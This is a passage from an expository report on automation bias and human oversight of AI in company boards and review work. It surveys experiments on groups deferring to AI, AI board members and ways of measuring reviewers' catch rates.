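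Directors also risk more by speaking up than a student does by contradicting three strangers, because they may lose a friend or their board seat. Pressure to conform could therefore be stronger in a boardroom than in a laboratory. If so, remote meetings would help more than the experiments with students suggest. The dissent that Cai and colleagues found is some evidence for this.

The bank can use both in-person and remote meetings. In the meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, teams that combined meetings in person with remote work shared more information than teams that used only one, though this finding comes from just five comparisons. The bank's directors could meet in person to discuss strategy or get to know a new colleague, and hold the acquisition vote by video, since the evidence gives them little reason to fly in for the vote.

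Companies could produce much better evidence. If 50 boards that each meet eight times a year tossed a coin before every meeting to choose between the boardroom and video, researchers would have 400 meetings to compare after a year. With access to the minutes, they could count how often directors asked for more information or changed a proposal, as Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach did in their study of Israeli companies.

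## Do groups catch AI errors that individuals miss?

In direct tests, groups have caught no more of a machine's errors than individuals have, and in one experiment groups followed its wrong advice more often. This is surprising because, by simple arithmetic, a board should be much better than a single director at noticing a mistake.

Suppose a board has nine directors, and each has a 20% chance of noticing an error in a paper. If each director's chance doesn't depend on what the others notice, the probability that at least one notices the error is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. But if all nine rely on the same AI summary, and either all notice the error or all miss it, the probability is only 20%, the same as for a single director.

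### Two people in a cockpit

Airliners have two pilots partly so that each can catch what the other misses. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether this works against automation bias, using the simulated flight task they had earlier given to students working alone. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, according to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

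In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through two-digit multiplications, which stood in for navigation and radio work. As in the earlier experiment, the gauges were always right, but the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid could make mistakes.

Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six instructions (54%).

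If one student misses 31% of events, two students watching independently should both miss only about 10% (0.31²), or about 0.6 events per pair on average. The researchers would very probably have detected a difference that large between 48 pairs and 48 individuals, so the second person must have added much less than an independent observer would.

The multiplications may have distracted the co-pilots. The co-pilots also had to speak up, because only the pilot could press the buttons. Social loafing is another possible explanation. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone. The crew experiment did not separate these explanations.

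Training helped a little. Students who had learned about the two typical errors still followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among those who were only told to verify each instruction. Training did not change how many unannounced events students missed, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

Mosier and colleagues (2001) ran a companion study with real pilots at NASA. Two-person crews still showed automation bias, so flying experience had not removed it. The study did not include pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

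### Groups with an AI adviser

The flight aid announced events and gave instructions, whereas AI in a company more often gives an opinion that a group can discuss. For *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Florida, each with eight facts such as age, race and previous crimes. They also saw whether COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used, predicted that the defendant would reoffend within two years. Some participants made predictions alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

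Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the accuracy of their predictions did not differ significantly from that of individuals.

These two results are compatible. Suppose an AI is right two-thirds of the time, and a group follows it 10 percentage points more often than an individual would, whether or not it is right. Following the AI more often adds 6.7 points to the group's overall accuracy when the AI is right and subtracts 3.3 points when it is wrong. The net gain of 3.3 points is small enough for an experiment to miss. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could conclude that group review was harmless, even though the group was catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

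Chiang and colleagues read the chat logs to see how COMPAS influenced the discussions. Some members used its prediction as a reference point for their first opinion, as an individual might, but groups also used it as a tiebreaker. Suppose one loan officer wants to grant the electrician's loan, another wants to refuse it and a third is unsure. If they settle the matter by pointing to the model's 11%, they ignore their disagreement, which was a sign that somebody should phone him.

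Groups did have some advantages. They were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and by one measure their decisions were fairer, because their accuracy differed less between defendants of different races. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied less on the AI but were no more accurate, apparently because they rejected good advice along with bad.

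This experiment gave groups little chance to use their main strength, which is combining what different members know. All the members read the same eight facts, whereas a bank director might know something her colleagues don't, such as that local builders are losing work. The members were also strangers typing to each other about defendants they would never meet. The results are good evidence that discussion alone doesn't make people more sceptical of AI, but weaker evidence about directors who each know something different.

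### An AI that argues against the AI

One traditional remedy for a group that agrees too easily is a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view to test it. People often play this role badly because they don't believe what they are saying or because they worry about how the others will treat them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

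Groups again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member first made a private prediction, then saw the AI's and discussed the case, and the majority decided. The researchers deliberately created a blind spot in the AI by leaving Black defendants with few previous crimes out of its training data. It predicted correctly for 66% of defendants overall but only 48% of those in the missing group, slightly worse than a coin toss. The electrician's bank would have a similar problem if its model's training data included few self-employed people whose income was interrupted.

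The four versions of the devil's advocate argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's opinion, and either asked questions only at the start or joined in throughout. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. One possible reason is that when a majority has already rejected the AI's prediction, arguing against the majority pushes the group back towards the AI.

A devil's advocate that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved how appropriately groups relied on the AI, but mainly for the kinds of defendant in the AI's training data. For unfamiliar defendants, the main benefit came from the version that only asked opening questions, and the statistical evidence for it was marginal. Groups with this version rejected fewer of the AI's correct predictions, which is useful but different from catching its errors. The experiment therefore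 gives little reason to think that a devil's advocate would have helped the electrician.

People who worked with the most effective version performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A board that chose its procedures by asking directors which meetings went well might abandon the most effective procedure.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

An experiment with business people appears to favour groups much more strongly. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia. Each privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned half to discuss the share with peers in small groups and half to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone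 made a second forecast.

Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports the results, which are changes from each group's first forecasts.

| Outcome | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | Rose by about $5.11 | Fell by about $2.20 |
| Accuracy a month later | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals, taken as a sign of overconfidence | More common | Less common |

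Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons. ChatGPT may have encouraged people to assume that Nvidia's price, which had been rising, would keep rising. Its detailed, confident answers may also have impressed them. People who talked to each other instead heard different opinions and didn't want to look naive.

The accuracy result is much weaker than one would expect from a study of 300 participants, because they all forecast the same share over the same month, which left only one outcome to compare them with. If the first forecasts had averaged $140, the peer groups' average would have fallen to $137.80 and the ChatGPT users' would have risen to $145.11. Had the actual price been $135, the peer groups would have been closer, missing by $2.80 rather than $10.11. At $150, the ChatGPT users would have been closer, missing by $4.89 rather than $12.20. Adding more executives would not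 have solved this problem, but testing more shares over more months would have.

The result about optimism doesn't depend on what happened to the price, and it has some independent support. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast stock returns from past returns. The forecasts extrapolated past trends too strongly, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. They were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow.

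The evidence on confidence is harder to interpret. A forecast as precise as $141.37 may show misplaced certainty, or the executive may have copied the figure from ChatGPT's answer. Working with others can also increase overconfidence, the researcher Julia Minson warns in the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*.

The experiment also compared two sources of advice. Half the participants could consult peers and the other half could consult ChatGPT, but none had both. It therefore doesn't show whether a group would notice an error in ChatGPT's forecast, because no group saw its forecast. It also doesn't isolate the effect of being in the same room, because no peer groups met by video for comparison. ChatGPT had no current market data, and an assistant that could look up the latest news might have given different advice.

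According to Çelebi, the study recommends getting a preliminary assessment from AI and then having a team debate it. This is sensible if the team really debates it, but in Chiang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, which used much the same arrangement, groups deferred to the AI more than individuals did. The order may matter, since directors who discuss a price before seeing the AI's estimate cannot use it as their starting point. Natali (2026) has designed a comparison between groups that deliberate before seeing the AI's advice and groups that see it first.

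### How much AI makes people agree

The more AI makes nine directors' judgments alike, the less they resemble nine independent readers and the more they resemble one. Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment gives a rough indication of the size of this effect. Biased AI advice raised the share of choices favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs from 49% to 90%. Two participants picked at random would therefore have favoured the same group about 50% of the time without AI (0.49² + 0.51²) and 82% with it (0.90² + 0.10²). The participants never spoke to each other, so the AI caused all of the extra agreement.

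Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues found a similar pattern in another part of their experiment, where consultants had to invent new products. Those who used GPT-4 had better ideas on average, but their ideas were more alike. This is still a benefit for a single consultant, but a firm that asks 20 consultants because it wants 20 different ideas gets less variety than it expected.

Using different chatbots may not restore much independence. Chen and colleagues report that language models in general tend to rely too heavily on trends, so three directors using three different chatbots could still receive much the same optimistic forecast.

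However, the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly ignored the AI's advice, so it can't have made their choices much more alike. Directors may also ask a chatbot different questions, and some will read the full paper. Even without AI, directors are not fully independent, because they all receive the same papers from the same managers. A two-page summary by the finance director can mislead nine people as badly as a chatbot's can. The 87% is therefore an upper limit that few boards would reach with or without AI.

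The table shows the cases in between, assuming each director who reads the full paper has a separate 20% chance of noticing the error. Each AI summary also gives a 20% chance, but everyone who relies on the same summary notices or misses the error together.

| How nine directors prepare | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|
| All nine read the full paper | 87% |
| Three read the full paper, six share one summary | 59% |
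| Three groups of three, each with a different summary | 49% |
| All nine share one summary | 20% |

A board can recover much of the lost protection if even a few directors read the original. The first independent reader adds 20 percentage points to the chance of catching an error, while a ninth adds only about three.

The 20% figure for a shared summary may also be too high. It is plausible when the error is visible in the summary, such as a loss rate that looks too low. But directors who read nothing else could hardly notice an omission, such as the higher loss rate missing from the summary of the bank's acquisition.

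### The director who notices

Noticing an error doesn't stop a bad decision unless the director who noticed it can change the result. Suppose the nine directors read the full paper independently and then vote without discussion, and only those who noticed the error vote against the proposal. The proposal fails only if at least five of them noticed the error, and the probability of that is about 2%. The probability is 20% for directors who share one summary, because when they notice the error, they all vote against the proposal.

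So independent reading is valuable only if directors tell each other what they found. If one director's warning is enough to convince the rest, the probability of stopping the proposal rises from 2% to 87%. This is a stronger argument for deliberation than the general claim that groups are wise, and it explains why a board that only counts votes can approve a proposal even when its most careful members have found the error.

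However, directors who notice an error do not always mention it. If each of them speaks up only half the time, the probability that the board hears about the error falls from 87% to 61%. In about a third of the cases where anyone notices, only one director does, and that director has to contradict eight colleagues who saw nothing wrong. The hidden-profile experiments also found that groups tend to neglect facts that only one member knows.

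The warning then has to be clear enough to outweigh the AI's version. A director who has read page 140 could say that the lender would be worth €100 million less if losses rose to 3%. If she says only that the losses "look a bit low", the others may well prefer the precise valuation in their summary.

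## Could AI take part in board deliberation or replace it?

AI already influences board deliberation, because directors use it to prepare questions and test proposals. In most countries it can't legally be a director. The best-documented AI system with a vote on a board has nearly always voted the same way as the board's human members.

### What boards use AI for now

Most directors who use AI seem to do so privately. *How Pioneering Boards Are Using AI* (2025) draws on focus groups with more than 50 chairs, vice chairs and committee chairs from Europe, Asia and North America. Most participants valued AI for their own productivity but avoided using it to improve the board's work.

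A few chairs go further. *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, from the business school INSEAD, describes a Swiss chair who puts his board papers through ChatGPT to find questions for discussion. An Austrian chair asked a language model for scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped his board decide that the deal was too risky. The company's managers now routinely include scenarios in their proposals.

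Managers can also use AI to rehearse for board meetings. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that some executives create digital replicas of colleagues to practise difficult boardroom discussions. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) expects executives to ask AI for the flaws in their proposals before directors can find them. A finance director who learns this way that her valuation depends on a 2% loss rate may recheck the rate, or she may just prepare a smoother answer to questions about it.

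*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised AI use in board activities. Most had no AI policy for the board. In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards and employs Jørgensen, so it benefits if boards think the matter is urgent.

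Chief executives seem keener on AI than directors are. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article from INSEAD, cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. A chief executive would need only one weak director on a board of eight to agree. Chief executives also have an interest in the answer, since the board can dismiss them.

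### Observers, advisers and one voter

Companies have announced several "AI directors" and similar systems since 2014, but most have had no vote. The table draws mainly on the International Bar Association's account.

| System | Company and year | Role | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong, 2014 | Analysed biotech investments | On investments, reportedly |
| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company (IHC), Abu Dhabi, 2024 | Board observer | No |
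| Alice Ing | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, 2024 | Virtual adviser | No |
| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan, 2025 | Board member | Yes, but the regulator calls the appointment unlawful |

VITAL assessed potential investments on more than 50 risk measures. INSEAD Knowledge considers it a faster data analyst. Even if the fund refused to invest without VITAL's approval, that would not have made VITAL a director, because a company can give a veto to any procedure. The electrician's bank, for example, lets its 8% limit block loans.

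Aiden Insight may take a larger part in discussion, though its title is more modest. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) reports that Aiden Insight follows IHC's board meetings live, supplies data and proposes solutions.

SKAI's position is much more unusual. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds state stakes in large companies. The government, its only shareholder, appointed SKAI to the board in September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) says the system analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. In BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a manager at the fund said that by January SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items. Like the other members, it had voted for almost all the items. It had therefore cast between 18 and 42 votes, probably none of which changed a result.

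Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal. Company law allows only human beings ("natural persons") to sit on a board, and the regulator told an association of minority shareholders that this applies to state-owned companies too, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The fund had replied to the same association that a special law lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov, a lawyer, points out that this law covers who elects directors, not who is eligible.

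Ospanov also points out that somebody has to sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes by post, and somebody has to give it the papers at every meeting. A court might regard this as delegation, which the law forbids, so he suggests that investors ask for compensation in case a decision proves invalid. The fund seems to have become more cautious about SKAI's title. It first told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, which gives the membership at the end of 2025, lists SKAI separately from the four independent directors. Birchall reports that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

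### A board made of chatbots

If one AI system can sit on a board, a company could in principle fill every seat with them. Researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School tested how such a board would perform, as Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots received the same agenda and discussed the same business case. Independent experts and AI assessors then rated all seven on eight criteria:

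- decision quality
- how easily the company could implement the decision
- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- depth of exploration
- performance of the chair

The AI board did better on almost everything. Assessors thought the human boards kept returning to the same points, made little use of the papers they had received beforehand and seldom set concrete targets. The AI board quoted figures from the documents, reconciled discrepancies between them and reached clear decisions with next steps. It did worse on the informal and interpersonal aspects of governance, such as building trust.

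The human boards' failure to use their papers is a weakness, and Justice Lee made a similar complaint about Star's directors. But the experiment had only one AI board and one case. The assessors judged how the boards reached and expressed their decisions, and there was no later result to show which decision was right. If seven chatbots discussed buying the lender, cited the 2% loss rate accurately and resolved to pay €400 million, with a timetable, they would probably score well. A human board that argued for two hours about whether 2% was believable, and went home without deciding, would score badly, even though it would not have spent the €400 million.

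The AI assessors may also have favoured a discussion that read like their own writing. The human experts gave similar verdicts, so this can't explain the whole result. But chatbots produce well-organised text whether or not their judgment is good, while people with good judgment still interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished.

A simulated meeting also leaves out much of what directors do. The chatbots worked from a fixed set of documents, which suits them. They could not hear from a friend that local builders were losing work, or phone a former employee of the lender. Nobody in the experiment had to answer to shareholders afterwards or work with the other participants for the next five years. These conditions made the task easier for the human boards too, but they removed the parts of the job where people are most likely to have an advantage.

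Using several chatbots may not provide independent opinions either. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared military experts in a wargame with language models playing the same roles. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, even when their instructions emphasised that they had to discuss the options. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may argue better. But chatbots that run on the same model may still share its blind spots, as nine directors do when they rely on one summary.

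In their article, Shekshnia and Yakubovich, who led the INSEAD and Wharton experiment, propose using AI boards to rehearse discussions and find blind spots. They do not recommend replacing directors. Yakubovich told Stern that he can't foresee a time when people will be sure that AI won't make major mistakes.

### Artificial fiduciaries

The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li makes the bolder proposal in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) that AI systems should serve as independent directors, with votes. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest, as directors must for their company. Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026) praises the article as a foundational contribution to a new field.

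Li's case depends on a weakness of human boards. Independent directors are supposed to have no ties that would stop them from standing up to management. But in *The Independence Illusion*, a commentary on Li's proposal, Resnick argues that they usually need management's approval to get their seats and often belong to the same social circles. His example is Block, a payments company whose board paid $300 million for a struggling music service owned by a friend of Jack Dorsey, Block's founder. A Delaware court dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, although it called the purchase "by all accounts, a terrible business decision". Friendship alone does not make a director conflicted under Delaware law. An AI director would have no friendships or career that could influence its decisions.

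One objection is that an AI director would reflect the biases of the people who built it. Resnick answers that these biases are easier to find and correct than a human director's friendships. He has a point, because a company could test an AI director in a way it can't test a human one. It could show the AI the same deal a thousand times, changing only whether the seller is the founder's friend, and compare the votes.

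However, although an AI director has no friends, the managers it is meant to supervise may control its supplier, contract and settings. Birchall reports that one chief executive, told about a new AI product for boards, said he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with it, and asked to pay half of what they cost. He was half joking, but a director that the chief executive chooses, buys and can switch off is not independent of him. SKAI has a similar problem, because it relies on a language model owned by a ministry of the same government that owns the fund, and the prime minister chairs the board.

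Resnick concludes that policymakers must either consider AI directors, if they really value independence, or stop pretending that directors are independent, if they prefer directors with social ties. But a company may want directors who are independent of its managers and have many ties elsewhere, because directors hear about the region's builders through those ties. Shareholders could also choose the independent directors without management's help, which would address Resnick's complaint about selection without involving AI.

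Another difficulty is that if 500 companies bought the same AI director, an error in it could affect all 500 boards at once, whereas a human director with poor judgment can sit on only a few.

### Why the law wants a person

Li's proposal would need new legislation in most countries. Delaware and Kazakhstan require every director to be a natural person. Britain requires at least one, according to the International Bar Association, so its rule doesn't by itself bar companies from the other seats. Ospanov notes that the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone in Kazakhstan with its own company law, also allows companies to be directors. An AI system is neither a person nor a company, so it can't be a director under either rule.

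The usual justification for requiring human directors is liability. A court cannot fine or ban an AI system the way Justice Lee did with Star's two executives. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm IQ-EQ administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, says in Birchall's article that nobody can vouch that a bot is "fit and proper" to be a director.

Liability for damages is probably the easier problem to solve. Where the law allows companies to serve as directors, a firm could take a board seat, follow an AI system's recommendation in every vote and carry insurance. Shareholders would then have somebody to sue. But because the firm's managers would be rubber-stamping the system's recommendations, a court might well hold that the firm had failed to exercise independent judgment.

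### Four roles for AI on a board

The arguments for human deliberation support some limits on AI in the boardroom, but far less than a ban. How strong the arguments are depends on whether the AI acts as an adviser, a challenger, a facilitator or a voter.

None of the arguments rules out an AI adviser that answers questions and analyses papers, provided the directors still judge for themselves. Larcker and colleagues think it could narrow the gap between what managers know and what directors know. A bigger threat to deliberation may come from an AI that advises only the chief executive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a chief executive who has an AI agent and can either deal with a problem alone or ask the board for help. It cites a large international survey which found that chief executives use AI more often than other executives. A chief executive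 who gets good advice from a chatbot may bring fewer problems to the board, so the directors may never hear of some they would otherwise have deliberated about.

As a challenger, AI would argue against proposals. *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, by Stadler and Reeves, describes a year in which they added AI to a company's executive meetings. They concluded that it was valuable because it differed from the humans. Their evidence comes from one company, with no comparison group, and the devil's-advocate experiment gave mixed results. Challenge can also become routine. Birchall mentions a director who asks AI to argue against every acquisition. If it objects to all of them, the board learns nothing from its objection to the lender until directors judge whether its reasons are good. If a director who supported the last ten deals opposes the next one, her colleagues have reason to take her objection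 seriously even before she explains it.

As a facilitator, AI could help to run the discussion. Shekshnia suggests that it could tell the chair when one director has talked for too long, another hasn't spoken or the board has overlooked a perceptive comment. This could strengthen human deliberation, because groups tend to neglect facts that only one member knows. However, the system would have to listen to the whole discussion, and Megan Pantelides of Board Intelligence warned Stern that its recordings could carry the same legal risk as a transcript.

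The argument from accountability does rule out an AI voter, at least when its vote could change the result. Suppose the bank's seven directors vote four to three to buy the lender, and an AI system with an eighth vote opposes the purchase. The vote is tied, and the purchase fails if the chair has no casting vote. Shareholders can question the three directors who voted against it, but their votes alone would not have stopped the purchase. The arguments that groups make better decisions give less reason to exclude an AI voter, since they would favour adding one if it improved the board's decisions.

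An AI system can also decide a matter without a formal vote. McEnteggart says some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. A board that does this gives its AI adviser more power than SKAI appears to have used in its first six meetings, and the minutes may record only that the directors agreed.

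## Which arrangements make human review effective?

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 and leaves 30. If she also wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 errors. After paying for 1,000 reviews, the company has 49 errors instead of 50.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. For each decision, review removes *c* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). It therefore reduces errors only if:

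*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

In the example, 0.40 × 0.05 is 0.020 and 0.02 × 0.95 is 0.019, so the reviewer barely passes. She would fail if the company bought a better model and she kept reviewing the same way.

| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 252 |
| 10% | 100 | 78 |
| 5% | 50 | 49 |
| 2% | 20 | 32 |
| 1% | 10 | 26 |

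The table suggests that a company should concentrate review where its AI is weakest. Suppose the electrician's loan officer has time to check 30 files properly. If she picks them at random and the model is wrong about 5% of them, she will on average correct 0.6 errors and add nearly as many. If she instead picks applicants with interrupted incomes, and the model is wrong about 40% of them, she will on average correct about five errors and add fewer than one.

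The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as reversing a correct decision, this reviewer is worth having even when the AI is wrong only 2% of the time. The bank and its customers may also disagree about how to weight the errors, since the electrician could lose his van over a wrongful refusal that costs the bank only a little interest.

### What a company must measure

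A company cannot learn these values from how often its reviewers override the AI. In the example, 19 of the reviewer's 39 overrides are mistakes, but the total alone does not show this, as with the approval rate for Claude Code. The company therefore needs to know the correct answer for a sample of cases, including cases that nobody overrode.

One way to test human review is to have experts re-examine the records. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics that used an AI adviser in 2024. They found harmful advice in 115 cases, and in 67 of those it reached the final record. Clinicians therefore kept out about 42% of the harmful advice, close to the 40% in the example. But they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases, so they may have kept some of it out by ignoring the adviser. We would also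 need to know how much good advice they ignored to tell whether they were separating good advice from bad.

Later events can also show whether the reviewer or the AI was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. When they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of those overrides may have been mistakes, though treatment could have cleared some of the clots.

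A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid their loans. It could estimate how many would have by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting any losses as the cost.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records her own answer first can't anchor on the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them.

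On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who decided before seeing the AI's assessment were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Because the AI was usually right, deciding first didn't improve their accuracy overall. The AI alone was 94% accurate across all findings, better than either group. The experiment and these differences were both small, so the evidence that deciding first reduces anchoring is stronger than the evidence that it affects accuracy.

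People who decide before consulting an AI may not stay independent for long. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made a diagnosis before consulting an AI system, while six doctors used it from the start. The specialists converged strongly with the AI once they saw its evidence. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that raises a larger doubt. AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the doctors and the AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone.

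The method is also expensive, because the company pays for a complete human decision as well as the AI. A bank might reasonably use it only for the kinds of files its model does badly on.

### Cognitive forcing and explanations

Deciding first is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's quick judgments so that they think harder. Other versions make people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

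| What participants saw | Found the ingredient, all questions | Found it on questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's answer and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| The same, with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong advice from 64% to 48%. On the questions where the AI was wrong, it recovered less than half of the accuracy people had lost because of the AI, and it made almost no difference overall. Participants also found the system more complex with forcing, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse. A company that lets its staff choose the most pleasant interface may therefore get one that encourages them to defer to the AI.

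The people who got only 8% right had been given an explanation, which is supposed to let reviewers spot faulty reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't study what it says.

The results from professionals are also discouraging. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several ways of presenting AI advice on chest X-rays. When the AI was wrong, clinicians' accuracy was low and varied little between formats. Accuracy on those X-rays was also low without AI, so they may have been harder to read. Explanations take time to read, but they may help an auditor or a customer who wants to contest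 a decision, even if they don't help the reviewer.

Training reviewers to expect errors is not enough to make their review effective. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound advice.

### Planted errors and second reviews

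A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their work. This may also keep reviewers alert, since they know there is something to find. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method with 12 people with teaching experience who were checking an AI system's scores for teaching videos. They rated how far they agreed with each score. When a planted error and a correct score were picked at random, there was about a 77% chance that the raters had agreed less with the error, compared with 50% if they could not tell the two apart.

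This figure shows that the raters could often recognise bad scores, but not how many they would have overridden. A company should record what its reviewers do with each case. It should also include correct cases in the test, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

With 100 planted errors, a bank could estimate a catch rate of 40% to within about ten percentage points. It would have to stop the fake decisions from reaching customers. The test would also cover only errors that are visible in the file, such as a forged payslip, and not a broken wrist that nobody recorded. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test people who oversee AI agents, but they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the results in performance reviews, and staff could learn to game the test.

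Second reviews find real errors. Another officer decides a random sample of files, including some where the first officer agreed with the AI, without seeing the first officer's or the AI's answer. The two officers therefore judge each file separately, unlike the pairs in Skitka's flight experiment.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a related arrangement for food assistance in the United States, in which AI flagged possible payment errors for people to correct. When the AI detected 60% of the errors it could in principle find, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only the flagged cases, and 25 did when ordinary review of other cases was added. With perfect detection, 21 reached it with flagged cases alone and 27 with ordinary review added. Ordinary review therefore helped more jurisdictions when the AI missed more errors. The simulation assumed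 how well human reviewers perform, so it doesn't test their performance.

Finding rare errors by random sampling takes many second reviews. The reviewer at the start of this section confirmed 961 decisions, of which 30 were wrong, so a second review of 100 chosen at random would find about three errors. A bank could plant errors to estimate the catch rate with fewer reviews, and use second reviews to learn which real errors its planted ones don't resemble.

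### Time, reasons and protection

None of these methods helps a reviewer who has two minutes for a 15-minute job. A workload limit gives her time to look for evidence, and breaks or rotation between tasks may keep her attentive. But limiting workloads means paying more reviewers, and that cost explains why Cigna avoided hiring more doctors.

Reviewers need a caseload limit, but the right level is harder to determine. Over the period of Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, the monthly number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed stayed stable and patient mortality did not change. Good AI may therefore let professionals handle more cases safely, although mortality is too crude a measure to detect many kinds of mistake. A bank could set its limit by raising the caseload gradually and monitoring the catch rate.

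Many companies make it easier to agree with the AI than to override it, because they ask for reasons only when someone overrides it. Requiring a written reason for agreement too would remove that difference, and might make reviewers notice when they have no reason to agree. For example, a loan officer could write "income fell for four months, cause unknown", which would give her a reason to call the applicant and ask about the cause.

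The evidence for this is indirect. Accountability for accuracy helped the students in Skitka's flight task, but that experiment did not compare written reasons for agreeing and disagreeing. Even one minute of writing per file would take 200 minutes of the loan officer's 450-minute day. She would soon paste the same sentence into every file or ask a chatbot to write it. The bank would do better to require reasons only on the files it has already selected for careful review.

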